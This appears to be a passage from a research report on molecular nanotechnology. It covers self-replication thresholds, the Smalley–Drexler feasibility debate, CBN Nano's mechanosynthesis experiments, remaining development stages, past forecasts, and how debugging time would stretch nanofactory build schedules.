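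Most RepRap owners had no reason to print another printer. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), by an early RepRap builder, says that an "infinitesimal percentage" of them did so, and that a mass-produced machine based on the design cost much less than printing one. This fits Hanson's argument that specialised factories usually beat self-sufficient ones. It also shows that R depends on the environment as well as the machine. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (Adams and Lipson, 2009) proposes measuring self-replication on a continuous scale, for a system in a particular environment. Its example is snowshoe hares, which multiply well in a northern forest, badly in a desert and not at all in deep space. Similarly, RepRaps multiplied when there were few other cheap printers, and mostly stopped once cheap printers were widely sold.

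Commercial machines could already make RepRap's plastic parts, and they made the first four printers. But no other industry could make a fabricator, so anyone who wanted a billion of them would have to build them with fabricators. Specialised plants might later take over production, as they did with printers, but those plants would contain fabricators too. RepRap is therefore good evidence that household machines might not copy themselves even if they could, but much weaker evidence that the industry as a whole would grow slowly.

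### Seeing the threshold coming

The threshold is a reason to expect a sudden jump in how much the machines can make, but not in the range of products. A fabricator with an R of 10 might still make only fabricators and simple blocks. The threshold also gives no reason to expect the developers to be surprised, if they measure the right thing.

The number of machines would be a poor guide to progress toward self-replication. Suppose making a copy takes a billion operations, any error destroys both the copy and the machine making it, and engineers halve the error rate every year.

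| Year | Errors per billion operations | Good copies | Average number of machines from one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.005% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 29% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 54% | No limit |

A visitor to the laboratory after three years would find that most seeds had never produced a working copy, yet a year later the machines could multiply until they ran out of supplies. Someone who had tracked the error rate would have seen it halve three times by the visit, and could have calculated that one more halving would be enough for the machines to multiply.

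In year 4, growth would still be fairly slow. With a three-hour cycle, going from one fabricator to a kilogram of them would take about eleven weeks. If the error rate halved again in year 5, the same growth would take two weeks. The sudden last stage that Drexler and Phoenix expected therefore requires the machines to go well past the threshold and their supplies to keep up with their growth.

This kind of forecast works best when progress comes in small steps. Fermi's team added one layer at a time, and each changed k only slightly. If a single fault causes most of a fabricator's errors, fixing it might cut the error rate a hundredfold in an afternoon, and R could go from almost zero to nearly ten. The engineers would still know what error rate they needed, but they might have no trend for predicting when they would reach it.

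Outsiders would also need access to the measurements. Fermi's team had plenty of warning from its readings, but the US government didn't declassify his report until November 1951, almost nine years after the pile went critical.

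## How far experiments have come and which stages remain

Nobody has built a fabricator yet, so nobody can measure its reproduction number. Scientists argued for decades about whether its basic operation, mechanosynthesis, could work. Since December 2025, experiments have largely answered that question for a few simple reactions. They also give the first real figures for how much progress the direct path still requires.

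### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C60, raised two objections in 2001. When a bond forms, the atoms around it also shift. Smalley reasoned that a machine would need a separate finger to control each of these atoms, and that so many fingers wouldn't fit into the space because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom might stay bonded to the tool instead of moving to the product.

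Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. In his designs, a tool holds one reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond and brings it to the chosen site. Existing bonds hold the surrounding atoms in place, so the tool doesn't need to hold them. The group transfers to the site if the new arrangement of bonds has less energy than the old one and the tool's motion can overcome any energy barrier between the two. Designers would have to choose tools and sites that meet both conditions.

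In an exchange of open letters in 2003, Drexler pointed out to Smalley that enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and asked what chemistry could do the same job in a dry machine. They were partly arguing about different machines. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that Smalley had criticised a device able to build almost anything, which was never part of the proposal.

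The Nanofactory Collaboration quotes a 2006 review by the US National Research Council. The review committee knew of no experiments that would support a reliable prediction either way, and it recommended doing such experiments.

The physicist Richard Jones, author of the 2004 book *Soft Machines*, worried more about the machinery than about the reaction. Nearly all the atoms in a very small part lie at or near its surface, where they may rearrange and spoil its shape. Heat makes every part shake, so finely fitted gears might jam. Friction between sliding surfaces could waste a lot of energy. The machine would also have to take in raw materials and release products without letting in stray molecules, which would react with its tools. Jones didn't claim that such machines would break the laws of physics. He thought that cells cope better because they make use of shaking and stickiness, which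 Drexler's stiff machines would have to resist.

### A microscope turned upside down

The new experiments come from the Canadian Bank Note Company's Ottawa subsidiary, CBN Nano Technologies. The subsidiary grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which Freitas has led since 2008, and he and Merkle have co-authored CBN Nano's papers.

The company's researchers use a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. In the ordinary version, a sharp metal tip hovers less than a nanometre above a surface, and a voltage drives a tiny current of electrons across the gap. The current falls steeply as the gap widens, so a computer can map the surface by moving the tip up and down to keep the current constant. But an ordinary tip is a poor chemical tool, because researchers rarely know exactly which atoms are at its end, and these can change whenever it touches something.

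*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup that swaps the tip and the workpiece. The moving part of the microscope ends in a flat patch of silicon, which is the workpiece. Identical molecules standing on the opposite surface act as the tips. Each molecule can image the patch and also react with it.

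The tool molecule has a rigid adamantane cage in which a germanium atom replaces one of the carbons. Three short legs attach it to the surface, and two carbon atoms stick out from the top under a protective cap of iodine. The team uses the tool to remove a single hydrogen atom from the workpiece.

1. The researchers etch a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall and heat it to 1,200 °C in a vacuum. This leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across at the top, which they coat with hydrogen.
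2. They scatter tool molecules thinly over a second piece of silicon and cool everything to about 4 K, or −269 °C. Some molecules land the wrong way up, so the researchers look for one whose image shows that it is upright.
3. They use that molecule to image the workpiece and choose a hydrogen atom.
4. They raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, exposing a very reactive carbon atom.
5. They line up this carbon with the chosen hydrogen, set the voltage to zero, bring the two surfaces 0.2 nanometres closer and pull them apart again.
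6. They scan the site. If nothing has changed, they try again 0.05 nanometres deeper. In the example they describe, the hydrogen moved across at 0.35 nanometres.
7. They check the result with a fresh molecule.

The reaction occurs even at zero voltage, which shows that movement alone causes it. The team calculated that an energy barrier of 1.2 electronvolts holds the hydrogen in place while the surfaces are further apart, and at 4 K heat would almost never carry the hydrogen over that barrier. As the surfaces approach, the barrier disappears, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon because that lowers its energy by about 2 electronvolts. The procedure removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

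### Adding carbon and removing silicon

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the same tool to add material. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the workpiece with voltage pulses, leaving two reactive silicon atoms facing each other across a trough. When the tool approached, its outer carbon atom bonded to one of them. As the tool pulled away, its carbon-germanium bond broke, and the pair of carbon atoms stayed behind and bent over to bond with the second silicon atom.

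By repeating this with fresh molecules, the team drew an X from nine pairs of carbon atoms. They also added a second pair to one already in place. The two pairs joined through a carbon–carbon bond, making a four-atom chain that nobody had reported before. In another test, they built two of these chains side by side in four steps.

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
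| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the whole structure without a mistake.

In nine of the 24 failures, the tool took a nearby hydrogen atom instead of leaving its carbon. The last step had a separate problem, in which the tool may have bonded to the finished chain beside its target or the newly extended chain may have joined its neighbour. This looks like a mild form of the "fat fingers" problem, since a crowded site allows more unwanted reactions. However, the intervals overlap, so the lower rate could be partly chance.

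In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on silicon without the hydrogen coating and found it much less predictable. It left its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts (54%). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the workpiece.

To make the second reaction reliable, the team replaced the germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left carbon behind. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms.

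These perfect scores measure only whether the right kind of reaction happened. The surface didn't always end up as planned, because removing one silicon atom sometimes knocked a second one loose. The team could find and remove the loose atom too, a simple form of error correction. Even with no failures in 163 trials, the true failure rate could be nearly 2%, far too high for a machine with millions of atoms.

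### What the results settle

A tool has now carried carbon to a chosen site and released it in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, so neither of Smalley's objections, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers", can be a general law of chemistry. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary in a cryonics publication, concludes that both have become design problems in these limited systems. The publication's readers have reason to hope for nanotechnology because it might one day repair frozen bodies, but the conclusion fits the data.

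Smalley was still right that release can be difficult. The first tool did the wrong thing almost half the time on bare silicon, and the team had to change either the surface or the tool to fix this. Theory only partly predicted the results. For the hydrogen-coated surface, a simplified calculation put the bond to germanium at most about 1% stronger than the competing bond, but in the experiments the bond to germanium nearly always broke first. For some time, designers will probably have to test new tools in the laboratory.

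All these results come from one company, which holds patents on the work and treats the underlying data as its intellectual property. Replication by another laboratory would remove most of the remaining doubt about the reactions themselves.

The evidence on Jones's objections is mixed. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from the bare surface, the neighbouring atoms sometimes rearranged themselves into new pairs, even at 4 K, which is the kind of behaviour Jones warned about. But the carbon pairs on the hydrogen-coated surface stayed in place for days to weeks. Drexler's designs also use coated surfaces, partly for this reason.

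The experiments don't test Jones's other concerns, because CBN has built nothing with moving parts. They also avoid most of the shaking by working in extreme cold. The typical distance by which heat displaces the end of an arm is

√(k × T / s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. The table compares a stiff arm with one a hundred times softer.

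| Stiffness | At 4 K | At 77 K | At 300 K (room temperature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 newtons per metre | 0.002 nm | 0.01 nm | 0.02 nm |
| 0.1 newtons per metre | 0.02 nm | 0.1 nm | 0.2 nm |

At room temperature, a stiff arm could still aim well, but a soft one would miss by more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond, about 0.15 nanometres. The silicon results at 77 K are encouraging because the shaking at that temperature is already half what it would be at room temperature. But a warm machine would also have to deal with loose atoms on its surfaces, which move much more than they do in the cold.

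### From hundreds of operations to billions

Although a 93% success rate is very good for a new reaction, it is very poor for manufacturing. Without correction, ten steps in a row would all succeed 48% of the time, and a hundred only 0.07% of the time.

Inspection could change this completely. If the researchers could find and correct every mistake, a hundred steps would take about 108 attempts. If they could correct nine mistakes out of ten, they would finish a hundred steps perfectly about half the time. To have the same chance with a part that needed a million steps, they could leave only about one mistake in 100,000 uncorrected. So far they have shown how to remove a stray silicon atom, and other kinds of mistake may each need a separate remedy.

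The gap in speed is even larger. If placing one pair of carbon atoms takes ten minutes, including all the scans, the microscope would place 288 atoms a day and take about 9,500 years to build a machine with a billion atoms. Drexler's proposed assembler would work 300 million times faster than the microscope. Even the slowest fabricator that Phoenix considered worthwhile, which would take nearly three hours to make its own mass, would work about three million times faster than the microscope.

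Some of this time would be easy to save. The researchers approach in small steps and scan after each one to learn at what distance the reaction happens. Once they know, they could move straight to that distance. But they also use the scans to catch mistakes. A fabricator placing thousands of atoms a second would need either a much faster way to check for mistakes or reactions reliable enough not to need checking.

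Each tool molecule delivers one pair of carbon atoms, and then the microscope moves to another, so a billion-atom machine would use up 500 million of them. The main difficulty is that the microscope has to visit them one at a time. Supplying that many is a smaller problem, because even if they stood 100 nanometres apart they would fit on five square millimetres of silicon. The Nanofactory Collaboration's 2007 study included reactions for reloading used tools, but CBN's published experiments use each tool once.

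Working in parallel would help, and it might not require self-copying at first. To test their method, Barrera and colleagues made an array of smaller silicon pyramids about four micrometres apart. At that spacing, a square millimetre would hold about 62,500 pyramids. If each could receive a pair of carbon atoms every ten minutes, the array would place about 200 atoms a second. But the tool molecules land at random, so moving the whole array at once wouldn't bring every pyramid to a usable tool. Engineers would need to arrange the tools in a regular pattern or move each pyramid separately.

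### The rest of the direct path

In 2025 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small research organisation where Freitas works, published three plans he first wrote between 2008 and 2010, one of them with Merkle. *Nanofactory Roadmap* lists them as a proposal for a complete development programme and two surveys of the equipment for a "molecular workstation", a laboratory instrument for building with diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration describes a 2025 publication from the institute as the first known attempt to set out a comprehensive experimental path to a working nanofactory.

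The first stage is the workstation, which requires, among other things, positioning accurate to trillionths of a metre, prepared surfaces, a vacuum, reactions driven by movement, and a small set of tools that can remove hydrogen, add hydrogen and place pairs of carbon atoms. Brian Wang, one of the first investors in CBN, estimates in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that the company has met 60 to 70% of the early requirements. The remaining ones could easily be harder than those already met.

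The table compares the main stages with CBN's published results.

| Stage | What it requires | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A basic set of reactions | Adding and removing several kinds of atom, and reloading tools | Removal of hydrogen and silicon, placement of carbon pairs |
| A solid part | Thousands of reliable steps, upwards as well as sideways | Chains of four carbon atoms and patterns of up to 18 |
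| A working mechanism | Parts that the machine can release, move and join | Designs and simulations |
| A fabricator | A nanoscale arm with power, control and a supply of molecules | Designs and simulations |
| A nanofactory | Very many fabricators working together | Designs |

Work on the first stage continues. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that CBN will next try groups such as C₂H, a carbon pair with a hydrogen atom at one end. Because the two ends differ, the tool has to control the group's orientation as well as its position. More complicated parts will also require this control.

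Moving to a solid part means changing the material as well as the size. The plans aim for diamond, but CBN has built on silicon, which the semiconductor industry has spent decades learning to clean and flatten. Philip Moriarty's team also switched from diamond to silicon after its difficulties with diamond. CBN could build diamond upwards from a silicon base. It could also make its first machines from silicon and leave diamond for later, which might be quicker but would require changes to many of the existing designs and calculations.

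A mechanism needs parts that can move, but everything CBN has made remains bonded to the workpiece. The Nanofactory Collaboration suggests reducing this problem by building some mechanisms already assembled. For example, two meshed gears and their housing could be made as a single sealed unit, so that no arm has to pick up the gears and fit them together. This would still require a reliable way to build parts with a gap between them without the facing surfaces bonding.

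The fourth stage would bring the largest increase in speed. Until then, a large microscope has to make every movement, so better chemistry can improve the products but can't greatly increase their number. A fabricator would move a tiny arm instead, and it could begin to multiply if its copies were reliable enough to pass the threshold for self-replication.

### The soft path

Chemists can make machines from DNA and protein by the trillion, but these machines are soft and can exert only weak forces.

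In 2006 Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami, in which hundreds of short DNA strands fold a long one into a chosen shape. Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich used the method in 2018 to build an arm 25 nanometres long on a DNA plate 55 nanometres wide. Electric fields swung the arm between chosen positions within milliseconds. It moved far faster than CBN's microscope, but it pushed with a force of only piconewtons, or trillionths of a newton. Pulling apart a strong chemical bond usually takes around a thousand times more force. Such an arm can carry a molecule to a site, but it can't force a reaction the way CBN's microscope does.

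In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecular ring that moves along a rod, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them to a growing chain. Each machine was slow, taking about 12 hours per bond, but around 10^18 of them worked at once. Together they made more than ten trillion bonds a second and produced milligrams of the product. However, the rod fixes the order of the amino acids in advance, and the machine uses up that sequence as it works. The machines make far more product than CBN can, but only one simple kind.

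Proteins can provide stiffer parts than a long DNA arm. In 2022, David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed protein rings that fit around protein axles, although only random thermal motion turned them. In 2023 the group released RFdiffusion, an AI program that generates new protein structures to meet a designer's requirements. Such programs have made it much easier to design the frames and connectors for the soft path's early generations. They have helped less with the later generations, in which soft machines would have to build something harder than themselves.

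Soft arms are weak and shake a lot, so their designers try to avoid relying on force or precise aim. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023), the record of a two-day workshop in San Francisco, proposes two versions of a "molecular printer". One would place molecular blocks. The other would activate chosen sites on a surface, much like the biomolecular printer Drexler described in 2015. Merkle's idea of using larger blocks would help with either version, because an arm that wanders by 0.2 nanometres can't reliably choose between neighbouring atoms but can choose between sites a few nanometres apart.

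The soft path therefore has no result comparable to CBN's carbon chains. Its components work, some of them very well, but the important test will be whether a programmable soft machine can build a solid that is stiffer than protein, in a shape its operators can change. Jones doubted that soft machines could ever build hard ones, and neither Simmel's arm nor Leigh's ring gives much evidence either way.

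### One barrier or many?

Many barriers of different kinds remain on both paths. New reactions can come one at a time, and each is useful to researchers even if the next one fails. Error correction can also improve gradually. But a fabricator does very little unless it has all of its parts: a working arm, a power supply, a control system and a flow of molecules. The early stages should therefore mostly widen the range of what laboratories can make. A large increase in quantity would have to wait for the fabricator, unless arrays of microscopes work much better than expected.

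Researchers could still overcome several barriers at once. For instance, a fast and reliable way to reload tools would help them build solid parts, mechanisms and the fabricator itself. AI may also shorten the design work at every stage.

CBN's history is also evidence about whether outsiders would see the transition coming. Snodin expected this kind of work to be obvious to outsiders for many years. CBN's existence was fairly obvious, since the company filed patents and the Canadian government announced a $40 million agreement to support its work around 2019. But its progress wasn't obvious. Wang describes the company as extremely secretive, and its first paper on removing atoms appeared 17 years after Nanofactory Corporation began.

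Forecasts have a poor record. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle thought an assembler might plausibly take one to two decades, and reported that most estimates ranged from one to four decades. In October 2006 Mihail Roco, then senior adviser for nanotechnology at the US National Science Foundation, said that advanced applications such as artificial organs or nanorobotic systems would probably take 10 to 30 years. The table lists these with forecasts from earlier in the report.

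| Forecast made | By | What was to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Phoenix | A nanofactory | Before 2015 |
| 2004 | Freitas and Merkle | An assembler | 2014–2024 |
| 2006 | Roco | Artificial organs or nanorobotic systems | 2016–2036 |
| 2007 | Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute | Arrays of machines that build solids | 2022–2037 |
| 2022 | Snodin | Advanced nanotechnology, if it is possible | Median of about 2110 |

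The first two dates have passed without an assembler or a nanofactory. The 2007 roadmap's range is still open, but the roadmap predicted that machines that build solids would come before the arrays, between 2017 and 2032, and CBN's four-atom chains are a long way from such machines. Snodin's date is the only one that allows for the slow progress of the previous decades, but it predates CBN's results, which are a reason to put somewhat more weight on earlier dates, especially for the direct path.

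Lack of money explains part of the delay. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that its members' time and equipment were worth about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. It thought $1 million to $5 million a year would be ideal. It also predicted that the first controlled mechanosynthesis of diamond would persuade companies and governments to invest much more. CBN has come close to that milestone, using carbon on silicon instead of diamond. If large investments follow, the pace of the past two decades will be a poor basis for predicting progress over the next two.

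## From the first nanofactory to useful products

Suppose a laboratory builds a fabricator that copies itself reliably. The main reason to expect a nanofactory within months is Phoenix's 2003 design, which has a 40-day schedule, but that schedule covers only the time the machines spend working. Phoenix wrote that nobody could estimate the whole period with any certainty, because it would also include debugging and redesign.

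### Growing a factory from one machine

Researchers would first have to connect the first fabricator, only 200 nanometres wide, to a power supply and a source of molecules. In one method Phoenix describes, a manipulator inside an electron microscope lays carbon nanotubes on the fabricator's contact pads, to within six nanometres, to carry electricity. Two hollow glass needles, with tips about 30 nanometres wide, pass a stream of dissolved feedstock across the fabricator's intake. The microscope's electrons might break bonds or charge the surfaces, so the researchers might have to coat the fabricator in metal before looking at it. Faults would also be hard to find, since inspecting the fabricator closely could cause new ones.

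The fabricator has room inside its casing to make two copies. It joins them side by side in one shell so the same signals can control both. The machines keep doubling this way until they form a sheet of 4,096 fabricators. This sheet builds the first production module, a box about 16 micrometres across with small cranes inside.

The factory joins blocks mechanically rather than chemically. Rows of tiny ridges cover the faces of each block. When two faces meet, the ridges interlock and spread apart, and a sliver of diamond slides into the gap and locks them. Phoenix chose this joint because nobody had shown that two bare diamond surfaces would fuse cleanly. The joint has to work on blocks from 200 nanometres to five centimetres wide.

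A finished factory takes up about 300 times as much space as the product it makes in one cycle, so it can't build a full-size copy of itself. But most of that space is empty, so Phoenix proposes building the copy collapsed into about 3.5 litres of dense blocks. The copy then unfolds, and its joints lock as the walls swing into place.

The full plan involves 57 machines after the first fabricator. Phoenix expected most of them to need little new engineering or testing, because each is mainly a larger version of the one before. That is reasonable, but small risks add up over so many steps. If each machine has a 99% chance of working the first time, the chance that all 57 do is 56%, and at 95% each it falls to about 5%.

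### Spare parts and shared faults

Background radiation would constantly break some of a nanofactory's machinery. Following Drexler, Phoenix assumed that a cubic micrometre of delicate parts has a 3% chance of damage in a year. A single fabricator is much smaller, so its chance is about 1 in 4,000 a year. But a full factory has so many fabricators that radiation would disable roughly ten billion of them in every three-hour cycle.

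Phoenix therefore put nine fabricators wherever the factory needs eight. Nine of these groups form a larger group, which again needs only eight, and the pattern repeats through four levels. A group fails only if at least two of its nine members fail. There are 36 ways to pick two members out of nine, so if each has a small chance q of failing, the group's chance is about

36 × q²

| Unit | Fabricators | Chance of failing in a year |
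|---|---|---|
| Single fabricator | 1 | 1 in 4,000 |
| First level | 9 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Second level | 81 | 1 in 6 billion |
| Third level | 729 | 1 in 10^18 |
| Fourth level | 6,561 | 1 in 4 × 10^34 |

The spares add about 60% to the mass of the fabricators. With them, the whole factory would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a year, even if radiation did ten times as much damage as Phoenix assumed.

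The formula assumes that the members of a group fail independently. Phoenix warned that some kinds of radiation destroy several neighbouring parts at once, in which case engineers would have to move the spares further apart. Moving them wouldn't help with a design mistake, because every copy has it. If a bearing in the fabricator tends to seize after a week, all nine members of the group will fail at about the same time.

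Yudkowsky has criticised Drexler's *Nanosystems* for assuming that parts which fail do so visibly and harmlessly. Phoenix makes the same assumption about his factory, though he gives reasons for it. A damaged fabricator will often jam, which is easy to detect, and the factory can then shut it down with the faulty block still inside. The factory can find other misshapen blocks by running a plate over their surfaces. But if two blocks joined wrongly at a level with no spares, they would probably jam the whole factory. Phoenix relies on the shape of the ridges to prevent misaligned blocks from joining.

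Faults in the first fabricators could be hard to detect. Phoenix modelled his fabricator on Merkle's assembler design, which has a shell of about 25 million carbon atoms to keep out stray molecules. A single error in the shell could let contaminants in and ruin the copy being built inside. The controller receives no signals back, so it would keep sending instructions to a machine that was making scrap. Researchers might discover only many hours later that the copy didn't work, and they would have little evidence of which of the roughly half a billion operations had gone wrong.

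### Designing before building

Design-ahead is possible because engineers already know the physical laws that would govern a diamond gear and can use them to calculate how much load it could carry, even though nobody can make one.

Phoenix made such calculations easier by using mostly plain diamond parts, with no details smaller than about a nanometre. A designer specifies a shape, and software works out how to fill it with atoms. These parts are stiff enough for engineers to use molecular mechanics, a method that treats atoms roughly as balls joined by springs. Doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take only about four times as long. The reactions that form the bonds need much slower calculations, but researchers would already have tested most of those reactions while developing the fabricator.

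Products would also use standard blocks. One 200-nanometre block has room for about 8,000 parts, compared with about 450 in a typical four-cylinder car engine. Some blocks would be solid diamond, and others would contain computer logic, motors or a light frame for other machinery. A 10.5-centimetre cube contains 144 quadrillion blocks, but a designer could describe most of it as a repeating pattern. Most product designers would never need to work at the atomic level because they could use ready-made blocks, which Phoenix compared to programmers' code libraries.

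Such a library would be useful only to the extent that its designers had guessed correctly about the machine. CBN has worked on silicon so far. If the first factory built in silicon, or used blocks of a different size, engineers could keep a product's overall shape but would have to redesign and retest much of its interior.

Freitas and Merkle want engineers to design the fabricator itself in advance too. They point out that *Nanosystems* gave several workable solutions to every basic design problem rather than a single one, so it didn't contain a design for a specific assembler. With a specific design, engineers could use what Drexler called backward chaining. They would start from the finished machine and work out which simpler tools could build it, then which still simpler tools could build those, until they reached something a present-day laboratory could make. Freitas and Merkle think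 this would shorten development significantly by showing researchers which experiments mattered most. They also warn that, as with a mountain summit, seeing the goal doesn't mean it is close.

Some critics think it is pointless to design a machine before anyone can build it. Freitas and Merkle reply that these critics treat technology as something that arrives on a fixed schedule, as if people reached the Moon in 1969 simply because the technology became available that year.

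Other critics say that one hidden flaw could make a whole design worthless. Freitas and Merkle answer with an example from Drexler. A machine needs five subsystems, such as a motor and a vacuum pump, and engineers have ten ideas for each. Every idea has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one idea works for every subsystem is then

(1 − 0.5^10)^5 ≈ 99.5%

This is a good argument that some version of the machine is possible, but a much weaker one that it would arrive quickly, because the chance that the first idea works for all five subsystems is only about 3%. Engineers who tested one idea at a time would need about ten tests on average. Five teams working in parallel would need about four rounds, which would take about a month if each round took a week, or about four years if each took a year. The ideas also may not be independent. For instance, many of the motor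 and pump designs might fail together if diamond surfaces turned out to be stickier than expected.

### The "Two-Week Revolution"

Ted Kaehler, a computer scientist, argued that debugging would be slow in a chapter of B. C. Crandall's 1996 collection *Nanotechnology*. The chapter's title refers to the "Two-Week Revolution", the idea that the first assembler might transform the world within two weeks. Kaehler asked how engineers would get past the learning curves and bugs that come with any new technology. He said they would have to test every new product and technique, so the disruption wouldn't be sudden.

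In reply to Kaehler, Phoenix argued that once a fabricator worked, the factory would need few new techniques, because it would reuse the fabricator's chemistry and many of its parts. He also argued that testing would be quick, and compared two kinds of computer chip to explain why. An ASIC is a chip made for one purpose. It can take months and thousands of dollars to produce, so its designers often spend months simulating it first. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits a user can rearrange in seconds by loading a file, so its designers may skip formal simulation and just try a design, see what goes wrong and change it. If a nanofactory could make a prototype in a day or less, Phoenix expected its users to work more like FPGA designers.

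Debugging means finding the fault, working out a change and building the new version, and a fast factory shortens only the last step. Phoenix accepted that faults inside a product might be hard to diagnose, and suggested filling prototypes with monitoring equipment or designing them to split open for inspection. Either method would help with something the size of a washing machine, but would not be much use with the first few fabricators, which have no room to spare and are hard even to see. He also called rapid prototyping "a mixed blessing", because products as complex as modern software would probably have about as many bugs.

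Phoenix's reply therefore works much better for products than for the machines that come before them. By the time a factory builds a newly designed pump, it has already made trillions of working blocks, so any fault is probably in the new arrangement. In the first production module, by contrast, a fault could be in the chemistry, the cranes, the computer, the joints or the way they all fit together. AI designers might work out a correction within minutes, but somebody would have to find the fault first.

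### A planned series of factories

Phoenix's plan mostly enlarges one design, whereas Hall proposed in 1999 to improve the design at every step. Freitas and Merkle quote at length from this original version of his "Zeno's Factory", which starts with a small framework, one assembly robot and a pile of parts. The robot climbs through the framework and fits together rigid parts that a separate machine makes. In later factories, specialised machines on assembly lines take over these jobs, and pipes and conveyor belts move materials between them.

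Hall supposed that each new design is 5.8 times as complex as the last but copies itself in half the time. If a factory copies itself in time T and its owners let it double n times before building the next design, all the copies share the work, and the whole step takes about

n × T + (5.8 / 2^n) × T

If T is the time a factory takes to copy itself, a step takes 5.8 T with no doubling, 3.9 T with one doubling, about 3.5 T with two, and 3.7 T with three. The quickest plan is therefore to double twice and then move on. Hall's first factory has about ten million atoms and copies itself in 28 hours, so the first step takes about 100 hours. Each later step takes half as long as the one before, so all the steps together take about 200 hours, or a little over eight days, although Hall gives the total as a week and a half.

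The series runs through about 25 designs and ends with a factory that copies itself in two thousandths of a second. The first five steps take almost 194 hours. The remaining 19 together take about six hours, and the last step takes less than a twentieth of a second. Nobody could inspect a new factory in that time, so every design would have to be finished and correct before the first machine started. Hall recognised this and said the real limit was the time needed to design the whole series.

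The eight-day schedule would grow to about a month if engineers spent one day testing each new design in the series, and to two years if they spent a month on each.

Slow debugging would also change which plan was best. Hall's first factory could grow into a kilogram of machines in about ten weeks by doubling repeatedly, without any improvement in design. If each new design took a week to debug, two or three improvements would be worthwhile, cutting the time to about five weeks. If debugging took a year, engineers who only wanted more machines should keep copying the first factory. A new design would be worth the wait only if it could make something the first one couldn't.

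### One schedule, two debugging times

The same calculation is possible for Phoenix's plan. Most of his 57 machines are enlargements, but at about six points the engineers would have to get something substantially new to work. In the table, copying is assumed to take 40 days in total, and engineers have to debug each of these six designs before they can go on. Debugging takes a week per design in one case and a year in the other.

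| New design | Copying alone | One week of debugging each | One year of debugging each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked pair of fabricators | 6 hours | 7 days | 1 year |
| Sheet of 4,096 fabricators | 3 days | 17 days | 2 years |
| Production module | 3 days | 24 days | 3 years |
| First cluster of modules | 5 days | 33 days | 4 years |
| Factory a few millimetres across, with pumped cooling | 22 days | 57 days | 5 years |
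| Full factory with outer casing | 40 days | 82 days | 6 years |

Copying takes about half of the total time in the first case and less than 2% in the second. If the machines copied themselves ten times faster, each schedule would be 36 days shorter. That would cut the first from 82 days to 46 but make almost no difference to the second.

The 82 days are close to the "three months or so" that Phoenix gave when Rawstern interviewed him. His forecast works out to about a week for each new design. That might be enough if the faults were mostly in software or in the arrangement of blocks that already worked, but not if engineers had to find a new reaction or redesign the fabricator. CBN had to make a new tool molecule just to get one reaction, the removal of silicon atoms, to work reliably.

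A month of debugging for each new design seems more plausible than a week, at least for a well-funded team that had simulated everything in advance. The factory would then take between seven and eight months, which most people would still call sudden. Phoenix's broader claim can therefore hold even with a good deal of debugging. It fails if several of the new designs take a year or more each, or if many of the other 51 machines also have serious faults. If all 57 machines needed a week of debugging each, the plan would take over 14 months, and if they needed a year each, it would take 57 years.

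Design-ahead would help most with the middle rows of the table, where engineers combine parts whose behaviour they have already measured. It would help less with the first two rows, because engineers would learn much of what they needed to know from the first few fabricators.

### The first products

A factory that worked perfectly might still be too expensive to use. Phoenix noted that very pure, complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars per gram. At $1,000 a gram, the feedstock for a one-kilogram product would cost $1 million, a thousand times Snodin's limit for APM that would really matter. Phoenix estimated that the electricity would cost less than $20 per kilogram. His factory could make its own weight in products in about nine hours, well within the three days that Snodin's speed test allows.

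Phoenix expected the feedstock to become much cheaper. The fabricators would sort the molecules they took in, so the feedstock could be less pure, and the factory could build miniature chemical plants to make more of it. But those plants would be new products with bugs of their own. Until they worked, owners would probably make only things worth having at almost any price, such as computers and some medical, aerospace and military equipment.

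Once feedstock was cheap, the simplest products could follow within days. Phoenix told Rawstern that nanofactories could make everything "from a wristwatch to a wastebasket to a washing machine". The wastebasket would be among the simplest, since it needs little more than a shape. A washing machine would take longer because its motors, seals and controls have to work together, but its designers could build a new version every few hours, and perhaps dozens in a week. A library of tested blocks would also give the owner of an early nanofactory more uses for it than Hall's comparison with ENIAC suggests.

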